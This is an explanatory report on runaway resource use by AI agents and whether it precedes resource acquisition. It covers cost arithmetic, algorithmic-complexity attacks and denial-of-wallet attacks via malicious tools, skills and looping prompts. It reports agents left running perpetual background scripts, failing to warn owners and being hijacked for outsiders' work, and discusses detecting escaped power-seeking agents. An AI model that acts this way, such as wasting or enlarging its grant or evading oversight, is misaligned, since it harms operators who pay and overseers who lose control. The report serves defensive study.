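# Runaway resource use by AI agents and whether it warns of resource seeking

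## What is resource amplification, and why might it matter for safety?

Resource amplification happens when a small input or fault makes a computer system use far more resources than its task needs. This report is about amplification in AI agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop. It chooses an action, calls a tool (such as a web search or a command on a computer), reads the result and chooses again, until it stops or something else stops it. A task that should cost a few cents can cost hundreds of dollars because somebody tricked the agent or because nothing stopped it.

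Resource amplification matters partly because somebody pays for it, and other work that depended on the same budget may stop. The other reason is more speculative. Some theorists of AI risk expect capable agents to gather money, computing power and access because these help with almost any goal, and an agent using up resources looks, from the outside, a bit like an agent gathering them. It is much less clear whether that resemblance is useful.

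### How an agent works and what it uses up

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To make an agent, a developer puts the model inside an ordinary program, called the host, that queries it in a loop. Michael Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, describes the loop in the company's coding agent, Codex, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). The host sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the host carries it out, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again.

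Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in *How the agent loop works*. A user asks an agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and sees three failures, opens the two relevant files, then edits one and runs the tests again. They pass, and the model writes a closing message with no tool call, which ends the loop. The task took four calls to the model. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *TokTier*, examined 153,951 model calls from two coding agents in everyday use and found that one instruction led to 3 to 5 calls at the median but 87 to 103 at the 99th percentile.

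The loop ends when the model stops asking for tools. A developer can also cap the number of rounds or the money spent, but both settings default to "No limit" in Anthropic's software kit for building agents.

The model also keeps no memory between calls, so each call has to include the request and every tool call and result so far. Usually the host resends all of it. Some providers store the conversation on their own servers instead, but Zhang, Xia and colleagues point out in *Persistent Billable State* (2026) that old tool results can still end up in later inputs, and the provider bills for them again.

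Providers bill mainly by the token, a unit of text that averages about four characters of English. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Web searches cost an extra $10 per thousand, and an agent that Anthropic hosts costs an extra $0.08 for each hour it runs. Tools also use processor time, on the user's computer or a rented one, which a token count doesn't include. An agent can therefore use few tokens and still use far too much of another resource. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) treats tokens, calls to paid services, rounds of the loop, web searches, computing time and money as separate resources, each with its own budget.

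### Why the cost grows faster than the number of steps

Resending the history has a consequence that surprises people when they first see a bill. Let P be the number of tokens in the starting prompt and T the average number that each tool result adds to the history. The first call processes P tokens. The second processes P + T, the third P + 2T, and the Nth processes P + (N − 1)T. Adding these up gives N lots of P, plus T multiplied by 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (N − 1), and that sum equals N(N − 1)/2. So N calls process

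N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T

input tokens in total, the formula that Zhang and colleagues use. It leaves out the model's own replies, which usually stay in the history as well, so it runs a little low.

Suppose P is 2,000 and T is 1,000. Ten calls process 20,000 + 45,000 = 65,000 tokens, and a hundred calls process 200,000 + 4,950,000 = 5,150,000 tokens. Making ten times as many calls therefore processes about 79 times as many tokens, and without discounts the input bill rises by the same factor. The hundredth call alone processes 101,000 tokens, more than the first ten calls combined.

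Repeated billing can occur even when the agent is working normally, because it needs its earlier results to make sense of later ones. Zhang and colleagues call this "an ordinary cost of continuity in benign workflows".

Caching removes much of the cost. The provider stores the processed form of earlier text and charges less to reuse it. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for reused text on most of its models and a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5. It also adds a surcharge of at least 25% when it first stores the text. Here is the worked example at Opus 5.5 prices, counting only input and assuming the cache never expires.

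| Model calls | Input tokens processed | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65,000 | $0.26 | $0.07 |
| 50 | 1,325,000 | $5.30 | $0.51 |
| 100 | 5,150,000 | $20.60 | $1.51 |
| 200 | 20,300,000 | $81.20 | $5.02 |

With caching, going from 10 calls to 100 multiplies the cost by about 23 instead of 79, so the cost still grows faster than the number of calls. Bolin notes that when the cache works, the computation needed to run the model grows linearly rather than quadratically. The customer's bill grows faster than that because the provider still charges something for every old token on every call.

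Records of real use show the same thing. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob et al., 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and Codex in their daily work. Of the 54.9 billion input tokens, 52.6 billion were history read back from the cache. The median call re-read about 119,000 tokens and added 875 new ones. Even at roughly a tenth of the normal price, this re-reading made up 59.5% of the total cost, compared with 11.2% for the text the models wrote.

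The growth is limited because every model has a maximum input length. As a conversation nears that limit, the host can replace the older history with a summary, which is called compaction, and growth resumes from a lower point. Zhu and colleagues found compaction in 9.7% of sessions. Other designs avoid building up a long history. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a host that passes on a fixed-length record of each step, and in *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) an agent splits a long job into shorter ones, each with its own short history. The quadratic growth therefore results from a choice about what the host keeps, and a developer can choose differently, at some risk of losing a detail the agent needed.

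An amplification factor is resource use in the amplified case divided by some baseline. Zhang and colleagues divide all the input tokens in a session by the input tokens of its first call. By that measure, the healthy hundred-call run above has a factor of 2,575, even though no attacker was involved. Measured against a normal run of the same task, its factor would be 1. Different studies use different baselines, so a large factor means very little until the reader knows which baseline was used.

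### Using, wasting and enlarging a grant

In this report, an agent's grant is the sum of money or tokens its operator has given it for a task, plus permission to use certain tools, files and machines. Ye and Tan make both parts explicit in contracts that give an agent a budget for each resource and a list of permitted skills, so an agent assigned to data analysis may not use a payment service even if it technically could.

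Suppose the agent that is fixing tests has a grant of $5 and access to one folder of code. If it spends $2 and the tests pass, it has used the grant. If it spends the whole $5 opening the same file again and again, it has wasted the grant, which this report calls runaway consumption (continued use that no longer advances the task). If it finds a password for a cloud account in the folder and rents itself a second machine, or edits the settings file that holds its spending limit, it has enlarged the grant, which this report calls resource acquisition.

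We can't tell these cases apart by the size of the bill. Editing one line of a settings file might cost a cent, while a stuck agent can waste thousands of dollars using only what its operator gave it.

Agents can waste resources this way without an attacker or a motive. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 software problems. The most expensive run of a problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same problem. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest runs to the next cheapest and then levelled off, and the costly runs contained far more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models cannot reliably recognise an unsolvable task and give up. This explanation is a guess, but it fits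 their finding that all eight models used more tokens on the problems that every model failed than on those that every model solved.

Enlarging a grant doesn't prove a motive either. An agent might rent a second machine because it misread its instructions, or because the extra machine was the quickest way to finish the job. Acquisition is instrumental only if the agent acquires the resource as a means to some further goal, and an observer can't tell this from the act alone. Published definitions don't always make these distinctions. *SysAdmin* (2026), a test that puts a model in the role of a system administrator who should hold no more access than the job requires, describes power-seeking as actions "orthogonal" to the goal the human set. Taken alone, that description would also cover an agent pointlessly re-reading a file.

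The distinction between wasting a grant of resources and enlarging it also depends on someone having set a limit. If an operator leaves the spending limit at its default of none, an agent that spends $1,000 hasn't exceeded any limit, and whether it wasted its grant or took more than anyone meant to give is partly a matter of opinion.

### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that runaway consumption is a precursor signal of resource acquisition, meaning that it comes first and makes acquisition measurably more likely. This could be true of single runs, so that an agent stuck in a loop is more likely to take over a second machine later in the run. It could also be true of models, so that a model that often wastes resources in testing is more likely to acquire extra ones once deployed. Evidence for one version wouldn't establish the other. Both are claims about rates, so a few cases in which waste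 came before acquisition would prove little if waste is just as common in runs without acquisition.

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) come close to stating the idea in *Signals in the Noise*. They interviewed 14 practitioners in fields such as AI security and open-source intelligence about how an outsider might detect an AI system that had escaped human control. They expect a power-seeking agent to leave traces such as billing anomalies and unusual spending on model calls. Their interviewees also saw "over-thoroughness", doing far more than a task requires, as one of the most useful signals.

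Over-thoroughness does resemble runaway consumption. The billing anomalies are weaker support than they look, because they would come from an agent that was already gathering resources. In Bollinger and colleagues' hypothetical scenario, researchers notice the strange consumption only after several copies of the agent are running elsewhere, which is late for a warning. They also say that nobody has checked their framework against a real incident, since none has been confirmed. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) similarly asks AI developers to report models "acquiring unexpected resources" as a possible warning sign. There, too, the sign is the acquisition, not any earlier waste.

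The hypothesis is attractive because the data already exist. Claude Code and Codex both log every session by default, and Zhu and colleagues were able to reconstruct the token use of each model call from those logs. The logs contain the model's reasoning only in encrypted form, so an operator can't read why an agent did something but can still see how many tokens it used, at no extra cost and without new research. If token use also gave early warning of something worse, tracking it would be among the cheapest safety monitors available.

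But a bill doesn't show why an agent used the resources. One sample usage record in Anthropic's price list has 105 fresh input tokens, 6,039 output tokens, two cache figures and one web search. A careful answer to a hard question could produce those numbers, and so could the first step of a theft. The cost of ordinary work also varies widely. The sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected cost $0.61 at the median and $9.70 on average, while the 99th percentile was $178, nearly 300 times the median. An alarm for unusually large bills would mostly flag developers doing long stretches of ordinary work.

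The operator's bill may also omit some of the resources an agent uses. If an agent rents a machine with somebody else's password, the charge appears on that person's account, and the operator's records show only the few tokens used to log in.

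## What did research on algorithmic-complexity attacks establish?

Small inputs could make programs do enormous amounts of work long before AI agents existed. An algorithmic-complexity attack slows a program down by giving it inputs that its algorithms handle unusually badly. *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) named these attacks and tested them on several widely used programs. The programs had no bug in the usual sense and still produced correct answers, but in the worst case they took hours to do work that should have taken seconds.

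### Average case and worst case

Programmers tend to choose an algorithm for its average speed. One example is the hash table, which programs use to store items and find them again quickly. It consists of numbered buckets, and a hash function turns each item (a word, say) into a number that determines its bucket. If the items spread out evenly, each bucket holds only one or two, so adding another takes about one step however many the table already holds, and adding n items takes about n steps.

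Before adding an item, the program usually checks for a duplicate by comparing the item with everything in its bucket. If every item lands in the same bucket, the first needs no comparisons, the second needs one and the nth needs n − 1. The total is n(n − 1)/2, the same sum that makes an agent's input bill grow faster than its number of calls. For 90,000 items, that is about 4 billion comparisons.

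Random items almost never all land in the same bucket of a hash table. With b buckets, the probability that n random items do is (1/b)^(n−1), which is 1 in 10^27 for ten items and a thousand buckets. But an attacker who knows the hash function can work out in advance which items will collide.

Binary trees have a similar weakness. A simple binary tree stores each new item to the left or right of earlier ones, and building it from n items normally takes about n log n steps. If the items arrive in sorted order, each one goes to the same side, the tree becomes a long chain, and the work again grows with n². This can happen without an attacker, since plenty of ordinary data is sorted.

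Crosby and Wallach measured the effect of algorithmic-complexity attacks on three real programs: Squid, which stores copies of web pages; Bro, which monitors a network for signs of intrusion; and Perl, a programming language with built-in hash tables.

| Program and task | Ordinary inputs | Colliding inputs | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squid, loading about 143,000 web addresses | 10.55 minutes | 14.57 minutes | 1.4 |
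| Bro, processing about 64,000 packets | 0.86 minutes | 44.5 minutes | 52 |
| Perl 5.6.1, storing about 90,000 short strings | under 2 seconds | 6,506 seconds | over 3,000 |

The baseline is the same number of inputs that don't collide. For Perl, these were strings that Crosby and Wallach had designed to collide in a different version of Perl. Each set of strings took nearly two hours to process in the version it targeted and less than two seconds in the other. The amount of work therefore depended on which program read the strings, and couldn't be determined from their number, length or other properties alone.

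The Bro result was the most worrying, because an attacker who overloads an intrusion detector can then act unobserved. Crosby and Wallach sent Bro colliding packets at 16 kilobits per second, which is less than a dial-up modem can carry. Ordinary packets would have overwhelmed their machine only at about 400 kilobits per second. Under attack, Bro used all of its processor time and dropped as much as 71% of its incoming traffic. The paper's abstract gives 71% as the loss after six minutes, but its detailed results give it as the average over a run of less than an hour. When the packets arrived at the same rate in a less damaging order, Bro dropped 31%. Crosby and Wallach ran only Bro's port-scan detector in these tests and expected a fully configured system to use even more processor time.

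### Three remedies from 2003

Their main remedy was universal hashing, an idea from 1979. When the program starts, it picks one hash function at random from a large family and keeps the choice secret. The family must have the property that, for any two different items, the chance that the chosen function gives them the same value is below some small number ε. One such family splits an item into pieces m₀, m₁ and so on, and computes

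h(m) = (c + k₀m₀ + k₁m₁ + …) mod p

where p is a large prime and c, k₀, k₁ and the rest are secret random numbers. An attacker can read the program's source code and still not know which items collide. Strictly speaking the worst case is still there, but the attacker no longer knows how to reach it. Universal hashing was slower than the crudest hash function they tested (33 megabytes per second against 50 on short inputs), and in a preliminary test it changed the running time of Perl scripts by no more than about 10% in either direction. For trees, programmers could use designs that rebalance themselves as they grow and so stay fast whatever order the items arrive in.

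Some programs were already safe because they had a cap. The Apache web server took quadratic time to combine repeated header fields, but it accepted only 100 fields per request by default, so the delay was too small to notice. A cache for internet addresses written by Daniel Bernstein stopped a lookup after 100 entries in one bucket. That works for a cache because it can safely lose data, which most programs can't.

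Other researchers had proposed that a server require a client to solve a puzzle, using some of the client's own processor time, before the server performed a computationally intensive decryption. Crosby and Wallach thought this was reasonable for operations that unavoidably require a lot of computation, but inappropriate when the only reason for the heavy computation is a poor choice of algorithm.

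### The same flaw, eight years later

Perl fixed its hash function, and one version of Ruby did the same in 2008, but most of the industry did nothing. In December 2011 Alexander Klink and Julian Wälde showed that PHP, Java, ASP.NET and several other widely used web platforms were still vulnerable. oCERT (2011), which coordinated the disclosure, called the flaw "practically identical" to the one from 2003. According to Klink and Wälde's advisory, *Denial of Service through hash table multi-collisions* (n.runs, 2011), one 2-megabyte web form could occupy a processor core for about 44 minutes on a common Java server and about six hours in a typical Ruby framework.

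PHP is more instructive because it limited processing time. An 8-megabyte form would have taken about four hours to process, but common settings stopped the work after 30 or 60 seconds. An attacker could still use the full 60 seconds with a form of about 500 kilobytes and then send another. Klink and Wälde estimated that 70 to 100 kilobits per second would keep one core busy indefinitely. The time limit applied to each request but didn't restrict the total processing time an attacker could use. The workarounds listed in CERT/CC's *Hash table implementations vulnerable to algorithmic complexity attacks* (2011) also applied to individual requests, limiting their processor time, size and number of fields.

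Universal hashing also had a weakness. Aumasson and Bernstein (2012) pointed out in *SipHash* that looking up an item takes slightly longer when it collides with another, so an attacker who times the responses can learn which items collide. Because the 2003 function is a simple sum, each collision gives the attacker an equation in the secret numbers, and enough equations reveal them. Their replacement, SipHash, uses keyed hashing, which mixes each item with a 128-bit secret key so that outputs an attacker has already seen don't help to predict new ones. The attacker can still find collisions by trial and error, but has to send roughly n² strings to find n that collide. The amplification therefore grows with the square root of what the attacker sends, instead of in direct proportion, as before.

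The flaw has kept coming back even though a good remedy is available. Python's first fix was off by default, and Aumasson and Bernstein recovered its secret key from two outputs. In 2025, V8, Google's JavaScript engine, adopted a new hash function that let attackers generate collisions again. Node.js (2025), a project that uses V8 to run web servers, rated this a high-severity vulnerability, but the V8 team didn't consider it a security vulnerability. Another case followed in March 2026. V8 had been hashing strings that look like whole numbers to the numbers themselves, which made collisions "trivially predictable", according to OSV's *CVE-2026-21717* (2026). *Developing a minimally HashDoS resistant, yet quickly reversible integer hash for V8* (Cheung, 2026) describes the replacement, which is meant to stop an attacker from reliably causing severe slowdowns.

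### An outage with no attacker

*Avoid Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, a short guide for programmers, names sorting routines and regular expressions as common tools that, like hash tables, have a bad worst case. A regular expression is a pattern for searching text, such as "any characters, then an equals sign, then any characters". Many programs match these patterns by backtracking, which means they try one way of fitting the text to the pattern and, if it fails, back up and try another.

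If a pattern has two "any characters" parts in a row before an equals sign, the program may have to try every way of dividing the text between them, which is roughly L²/2 ways for a text of L characters. Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, counted 23 steps to match a three-character text and 555 to match one of 22 characters. A text of 20 characters with no equals sign took 4,067 steps, because the program had to try every possibility before reporting no match.

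Cloudflare, where Graham-Cumming worked, runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. Its firewall checks web requests against a large set of rules, many of which contain regular expressions. At 13:42 UTC on 2 July 2019, an engineer deployed a new rule whose regular expression had two such parts in a row. The rule was in a test mode and couldn't block anything, but the firewall still ran it on live traffic, and it spread worldwide in seconds. The first alert came three minutes later. Use of the processors handling web traffic rose to nearly 100% worldwide, visitors saw error pages, and Cloudflare lost 80% of its traffic.

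Some engineers wondered at first whether this was a new type of attack. By 14:00 they had ruled that out and identified the firewall as the cause, with the help of processor data from an affected machine. They then had trouble turning it off, because the login system for their internal control panel was a Cloudflare product and had gone down too. They disabled the firewall worldwide at 14:07, and traffic was back to normal two minutes later. The outage had lasted 27 minutes. They turned the firewall back on at 14:52, after testing the fix in one city.

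The bad pattern is only one of eleven causes that Graham-Cumming lists. Weeks earlier, Cloudflare's staff had accidentally removed a safeguard against excessive processor use during a rewrite meant to reduce the firewall's processor time. The tests checked whether the firewall blocked the right requests, but not how much processor time it used. Cloudflare also released firewall rules without the staged process it used for its other software, because it wanted to respond to new threats quickly.

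Afterwards Cloudflare restored the safeguard, inspected all 3,868 managed rules and began adding processor measurements to its tests. It also planned to switch to software with a guaranteed running time. Ken Thompson described the method for this in 1968, which is to follow all the possible matches at once while reading each character of the text only once. The work then grows in proportion to the length of the text, whatever the text contains, and the method works without the secret that universal hashing needs.

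Cloudflare (2019) told its customers the same day that "This was not an attack", but on a graph of processor load it looked just like one. The engineers could tell the difference only by finding out what the processors were working on and where that work had come from. An operator looking at an agent's token count has the same difficulty, because the count rises in the same way whether an outsider has tricked the agent or the agent has got stuck by itself.

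### Sponge examples

Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to neural networks in *Sponge Examples*. A sponge example is an input, no longer than a normal one, that makes a network use as much energy or time as possible. They found two main ways for text to do this. One was to use unfamiliar words, which split into more tokens. In one example, a single typo in a long word raised its count from four tokens to seven. The other was to make the output longer. A translation model produces one token at a time until it produces an end-of-sentence token, so an input that delays this token keeps the model running.

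In tests on language models, sponge examples increased energy use by a factor of up to 26 and delay by a factor of up to 30 compared with natural text. Energy use in image classifiers rose by only 1% to 3%. These networks process images of a fixed size in a fixed sequence of steps, so their worst case is close to their average. The large increases occurred in systems that determined how long to keep running.

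Shumailov and colleagues also tested Microsoft's commercial translation service, knowing nothing about its internals and measuring only its response times. Inputs of 50 characters increased the response time from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, a factor of 6,000, and some of the translations ran to thousands of characters. The factor of 6,000 applies only to time, because the researchers could only guess at how much energy the service used. They reported the problem to Microsoft.

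Later research mostly widened the range of targets. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) showed that someone who controls part of a network's training can make it use more energy on every input, without needing special inputs. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) covers attacks on object detectors and on networks that adjust their computation to each input. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) tests spiking neural networks, which can save energy by keeping most of their units inactive.

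### How far the analogy with agents goes

Limiting the number of requests doesn't limit the work they cause, and this applies directly to agents. Bro could normally process 1,200 packets per second but managed only 24 when the packets collided, and Cloudflare's outage happened under its usual traffic. Shumailov and colleagues drew the same conclusion about limits on how often a customer may query a model, because a sponge example makes each query take more computation without raising the number of queries. The problem is greater for agents because one instruction can lead to three model calls or to a hundred, so a limit of, say, twenty instructions an hour hardly limits the bill.

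The remedies transfer less well to agents. Anyone can calculate a hash table's worst case in advance. If a server accepts at most 10,000 fields, it will make at most about 50 million comparisons, and the operator can decide whether that is acceptable. An open-ended agent loop has no known bound of this sort, because nobody can work out from the length of a request how many model calls it will take. The model's maximum input length limits each call but not the number of calls. A single tool call may also never end, because an agent that can run commands can start any program, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will finish. An agent's resource use can therefore be bounded dependably only by a limit that somebody imposes from outside.

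Agents also have no equivalent of Thompson's method, which gives the same answers as backtracking within a guaranteed time limit. Caching and shorter histories reduce the computation in each call, but they don't limit how many calls the agent makes. The remaining options are caps and prices, such as the fee that Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs, charges for each step of computation. Shumailov and colleagues proposed a cap for neural networks that sets a threshold based on how much energy or time natural inputs take and returns an error for any input that exceeds it. This works well if ordinary inputs all take roughly the same energy or time, but ordinary agent sessions vary so much that a threshold low enough to catch most waste would also stop a lot of useful work.

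None of these systems had goals, yet they used all the processor time available to them, so extreme consumption alone isn't evidence that a system is seeking resources. But this research can't show that runaway consumption in agents is harmless, because the analogy also fails on this point. A hash table can't acquire more resources than it is given. The machine in the Bro experiments had two processors, but Bro could use only one and had no way to take over the other, however far behind it fell. An agent that can run commands and read files full of passwords may well be able to acquire more resources.

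## How can an outsider make an agent use far more than its task needs?

An attacker can try to reach an agent through the text it takes in, including its user's request, web pages, emails, messages from other agents and the replies of every tool it calls. Most of the published attacks go through tools. Anyone can write a tool and offer it to other people's agents, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In the attack that Zhang and colleagues study, the outsider controls only what one such tool sends back, and needs no password, no access to the victim's computer and no influence over the model. The victim's agent calls the tool during an ordinary task, and the victim pays for the resources it then uses. An attack that harms its victim by running up a bill is called a denial-of-wallet attack.

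An agent's bill depends on how much the model writes, how many steps the agent takes and how much history the host resends at each step. An attacker can increase any of these. The increases compound, because long outputs add to the history and every extra step resends it.

### Longer outputs

Earlier attacks on chatbots tried to make the model write one enormous reply, so the provider's cap on reply length also limited the damage. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, got around this cap by spreading the output over several tool calls. They changed only the text that a tool shows to the agent. The agent then called the same tool several times, writing a great deal each time, before the tool returned the correct result.

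The researchers tested this attack on six models with 464 questions that each needed a single tool, and compared each model with itself using the unmodified tool. On one of the two question sets, Mistral Large normally wrote 87 tokens per question but wrote 57,255 under attack, 658 times as many. The paper's abstract calls this a 658-fold increase in cost per query, but the figure counts output tokens, not money. At Claude Opus 5.5's output price, 57,255 tokens would cost about $1.15.

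The smallest factor was about 65, for a model called Seed-32B. Under attack, Seed-32B wrote 85,037 tokens per question, more than Mistral Large did. Its factor was still only a tenth of Mistral Large's because it also wrote much more without an attack.

Depending on the model and question set, the agents fell for the attack but still answered correctly in 76% to 96% of cases, compared with a normal success rate of 84% to 100%. A user who looked only at the answers would notice little except the delay. Monitoring models that look for unsafe content flagged fewer than 3% of the attacked sessions, because the text itself contained nothing unsafe. Limits did cap token and tool use, but the attack tended to use up whatever they allowed.

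The attack raised the energy Llama 3.3 used on one question set from 5.6 to 3,159 watt-hours. Other users of the same hardware would notice, because a harmless job that Zhou and colleagues ran on the same machine slowed to about half its normal speed on average.

### More steps

An agent can also take too many steps without writing much at any of them. In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) wrote 14 simple tools that prompt the agent to do more checking, refinement or extra analysis. Each request looks reasonable alone, but together the tools send the agent into a loop.

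Lee and colleagues added these 14 tools to the 44 ordinary ones in a coding agent, Qwen-Code, and gave it seven programming problems that all the models could normally solve. With the model MiniMax-M2, the added tools raised average use from 45,900 tokens to 6.5 million, a factor of 142, and the work took 27 times as long. The smallest increase among the five models was a factor of 5.5. Some runs exhausted their budgets without producing anything, and the researchers had to stop them.

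A simpler general-purpose agent with 100 ordinary tools fared better, with factors of up to 14.6, but its answers often became less accurate. On a set of programming problems, GLM-4.7 fell from 41% correct to 9% and Qwen3-Coder from 30% to 3%. On a set of difficult science questions, most models kept nearly their usual accuracy while using several times as many tokens. Lee and colleagues also tried stopping the models from writing words that signal hesitation, such as "wait" and "however". The factor still reached 15.4, because banning those words shortens each step but doesn't reduce the number of steps.

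An agent can get stuck in a loop even when its tools are truthful. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that sells an agent to businesses for a flat subscription and itself pays for the model. The attacker is a customer who supplies a tool that accurately reports whether a background job, such as synchronising a staff directory, has finished. The customer asks the agent to make sure the job has finished before stopping, but the job may never finish if other people keep making changes.

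In one test, Qwen3.8-27B had to create a chat channel and post a message in it. With no new changes, it made 5 tool calls. When the changes kept coming, it made 40 calls, including 36 status checks, and stopped only because it reached its 40-turn limit. When the changes stopped after ten, it made 37 calls and finished normally. In a similar test with a limit of 200, it made 200 calls in all three runs. The channel and the message were there every time.

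It is debatable whether the agent did anything wrong here. The customer asked it to wait, and it did, but it kept running a language model to check on the job when a simple program could have done the checking with almost no computing power. It could also have stopped and told the customer that the job was still running.

Yu and colleagues found their largest proportional increase in a test where the agent operates simulated apps. On one task, Claude Sonnet 5 normally made 29 requests to the apps but made about 2,700 under attack, a factor of 94. That was unusually high; across five sets of business tasks, the typical factor (a geometric mean) was about 4 for Sonnet 5 and 19 for Qwen.

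### Loops in a live setting

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that ran around the clock for two weeks, each with its own virtual machine, email and chat account. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal assistants. Twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave, including by getting them stuck in loops.

Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one down. It turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages. This false alarm led Shapira and colleagues to try four times to produce a real loop, with someone other than the owner giving the instructions.

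- An agent named Ash had to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. It did so for about three minutes, decided that the files were stable and stopped.
- Ash then had to watch a file that its own checks kept changing. It wrote two background scripts that would run forever and announced that the setup was complete. Asked what would happen with ten such files, it correctly predicted wasted resources, but left the two scripts running and offered to build a larger version.
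- Ash had to compare notes with another agent, Flux. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began publishing its source code so that the two could compare. After about six minutes it sorted out the confusion and ended the conversation without any help.
- Ash and Flux each had to reply to whatever the other wrote. They were still going at least nine days later, by which time they had designed a protocol for working together, and Flux had scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

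So the agents sometimes stopped by themselves, even in a loop with no fixed end. How long a loop lasts is also a poor guide to its cost. The nine-day conversation used about 60,000 tokens, roughly what Mistral Large wrote for a single question in Zhou and colleagues' attack. Even at Opus 5.5's output price, that many tokens would cost $1.20, though the count may leave out history that the models re-read.

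The background scripts may matter more than the conversation. They use processor time but no tokens, so an operator watching only the model bill wouldn't notice them. Storage can also run out unnoticed. In a separate test, Shapira and colleagues emailed an agent large attachments until the mail server stopped working, and the agent never warned its owner. In both cases the agents wasted machines and accounts they already had permission to use, so this was runaway consumption, not resource acquisition.

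### A longer history

Because the host resends old tool results, a tool that returns a lot of text can make the agent's owner pay for that text many times. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a hostile tool that padded its replies and gave the agent a plausible reason to call it again. They ran 243 sessions on six model families, including ordinary sessions for comparison.

The largest factor was 14,293, for Mistral Large. The measure divides by the input of a session's first call, and these sessions opened with a request of two to ten tokens, so the divisor was tiny. Ordinary sessions also score well above 1 on this measure, with medians between 1 and 55 depending on the model.

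The bills were still small. At list prices, the most expensive attacked session cost $3.40 and the median one 72 cents, while the most expensive ordinary session cost 2.5 cents. In a separate test on a cheap model, two attacked sessions running at once spent about 12 cents a minute, so spending $10 would take almost an hour and a half. An attacker would need many sessions, or a victim who leaves agents running unattended, to do serious financial harm.

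Most of the extra cost seems to have come from keeping the session going. When Zhang and colleagues compared attacked and ordinary four-turn sessions, the attacked ones cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much after caching discounts. The padding would matter more in a longer session, since the host resends it more often, but the attacker first has to get the agent to continue, which didn't always work. With one version of the attack, at least half the runs on Llama 3.3 ended after a single call, although another run reached a factor of 2,436.

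In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on commercial models in a full OpenClaw installation, using a malicious skill. A skill is a package of instructions and code that an owner installs to give an agent a new ability. This one made the agent go through several rounds of pointless verification before it got its answer.

| Model | Ordinary request | Most expensive attacked request | Factor (cost) | Right answer? |
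|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.019 | $0.286 | 14.8 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.008 | $0.023 | 2.9 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.187 | $1.011 | 5.4 | No |

These costs use list prices without caching discounts, so the real bills would have been lower. Across all versions of the attack, input tokens rose by a factor of 2.7 to 16.4. In an earlier version of the study, which Zhang and colleagues cite, the factor was 6 to 7.

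The skill demanded long, tedious outputs, but the models soon limited the damage by writing short scripts to produce them. Gemini never wrote more than 1,273 tokens in total, but its bill still rose because each round re-sent a long history that included the host's own instructions and those of every installed skill.

### Putting the agent to work for somebody else

All these attacks waste the victim's computing power, but an outsider could also make use of it. LeechHijack, an attack published in 2025 that Zhang and colleagues summarise, does this with a malicious tool. The agent calls the tool for a legitimate reason, and the tool's reply adds work the victim never authorised. Its designers measured whether the agent still did its original task correctly, and they audited the agent's memory afterwards.

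In an attack like this, the outsider, not the agent, gains resources. The agent may never exceed the resources it was granted, and the session needn't contain any loops or repeated steps, because the stolen computation could be efficient. An operator looking for waste might therefore miss the attack. An operator looking for resource seeking might see the agent working steadily on something nobody had asked for and conclude that it had a goal of its own.

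### Why the factors can't be compared

It is tempting to rank the attacks by their factors, but each study counts something different and divides it by something different.

| Study | What it counts | Baseline | Largest factor | Actual size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Input tokens per session | The session's own first call | 14,293 | Most expensive priced session: $3.40 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Output tokens per question | The same questions with an honest tool | 658 | 57,255 output tokens |
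| Lee and colleagues | All tokens per problem | The same agent without the added tools | 142 | 6.5 million tokens |
| Yu and colleagues | Requests to apps | A normal run of the task | 94 | About 2,700 requests |
| Dong and colleagues | Input tokens per request | A typical ordinary request | 16.4 | 218,697 input tokens, $0.29 |

A different baseline can change a factor enormously while barely changing the number of tokens processed. The healthy hundred-call run in the first section had a factor of 2,575 by Zhang and colleagues' measure. If its starting prompt had been 20 tokens long instead of 2,000, and everything else had stayed the same, the run would have processed about 4.95 million tokens, 4% fewer, and its factor would have been about 247,600.

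Sensible baselines can give different factors for the same attack. In Yu and colleagues' test, Qwen made 40 calls, which was 8 times as many as with the added tool and no new changes, but 10 times as many as without the attack. If a loop never ends by itself, the factor mostly reflects the limit the researchers chose. Raising Qwen's limit from 40 to 200 calls raised its factor from 8 to 40, though the agent was no more vulnerable than before.

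Cost doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to the number of tokens. Yu and colleagues' attack multiplied total tokens by 8.7 at the median, but only by 1.6 when they counted the re-read history once instead of at every call. With caching, the increase in the bill would probably fall between those two figures. In Dong and colleagues' test, Sonnet 4.6's factor was about a third of Gemini's, but its bill was three and a half times as large.

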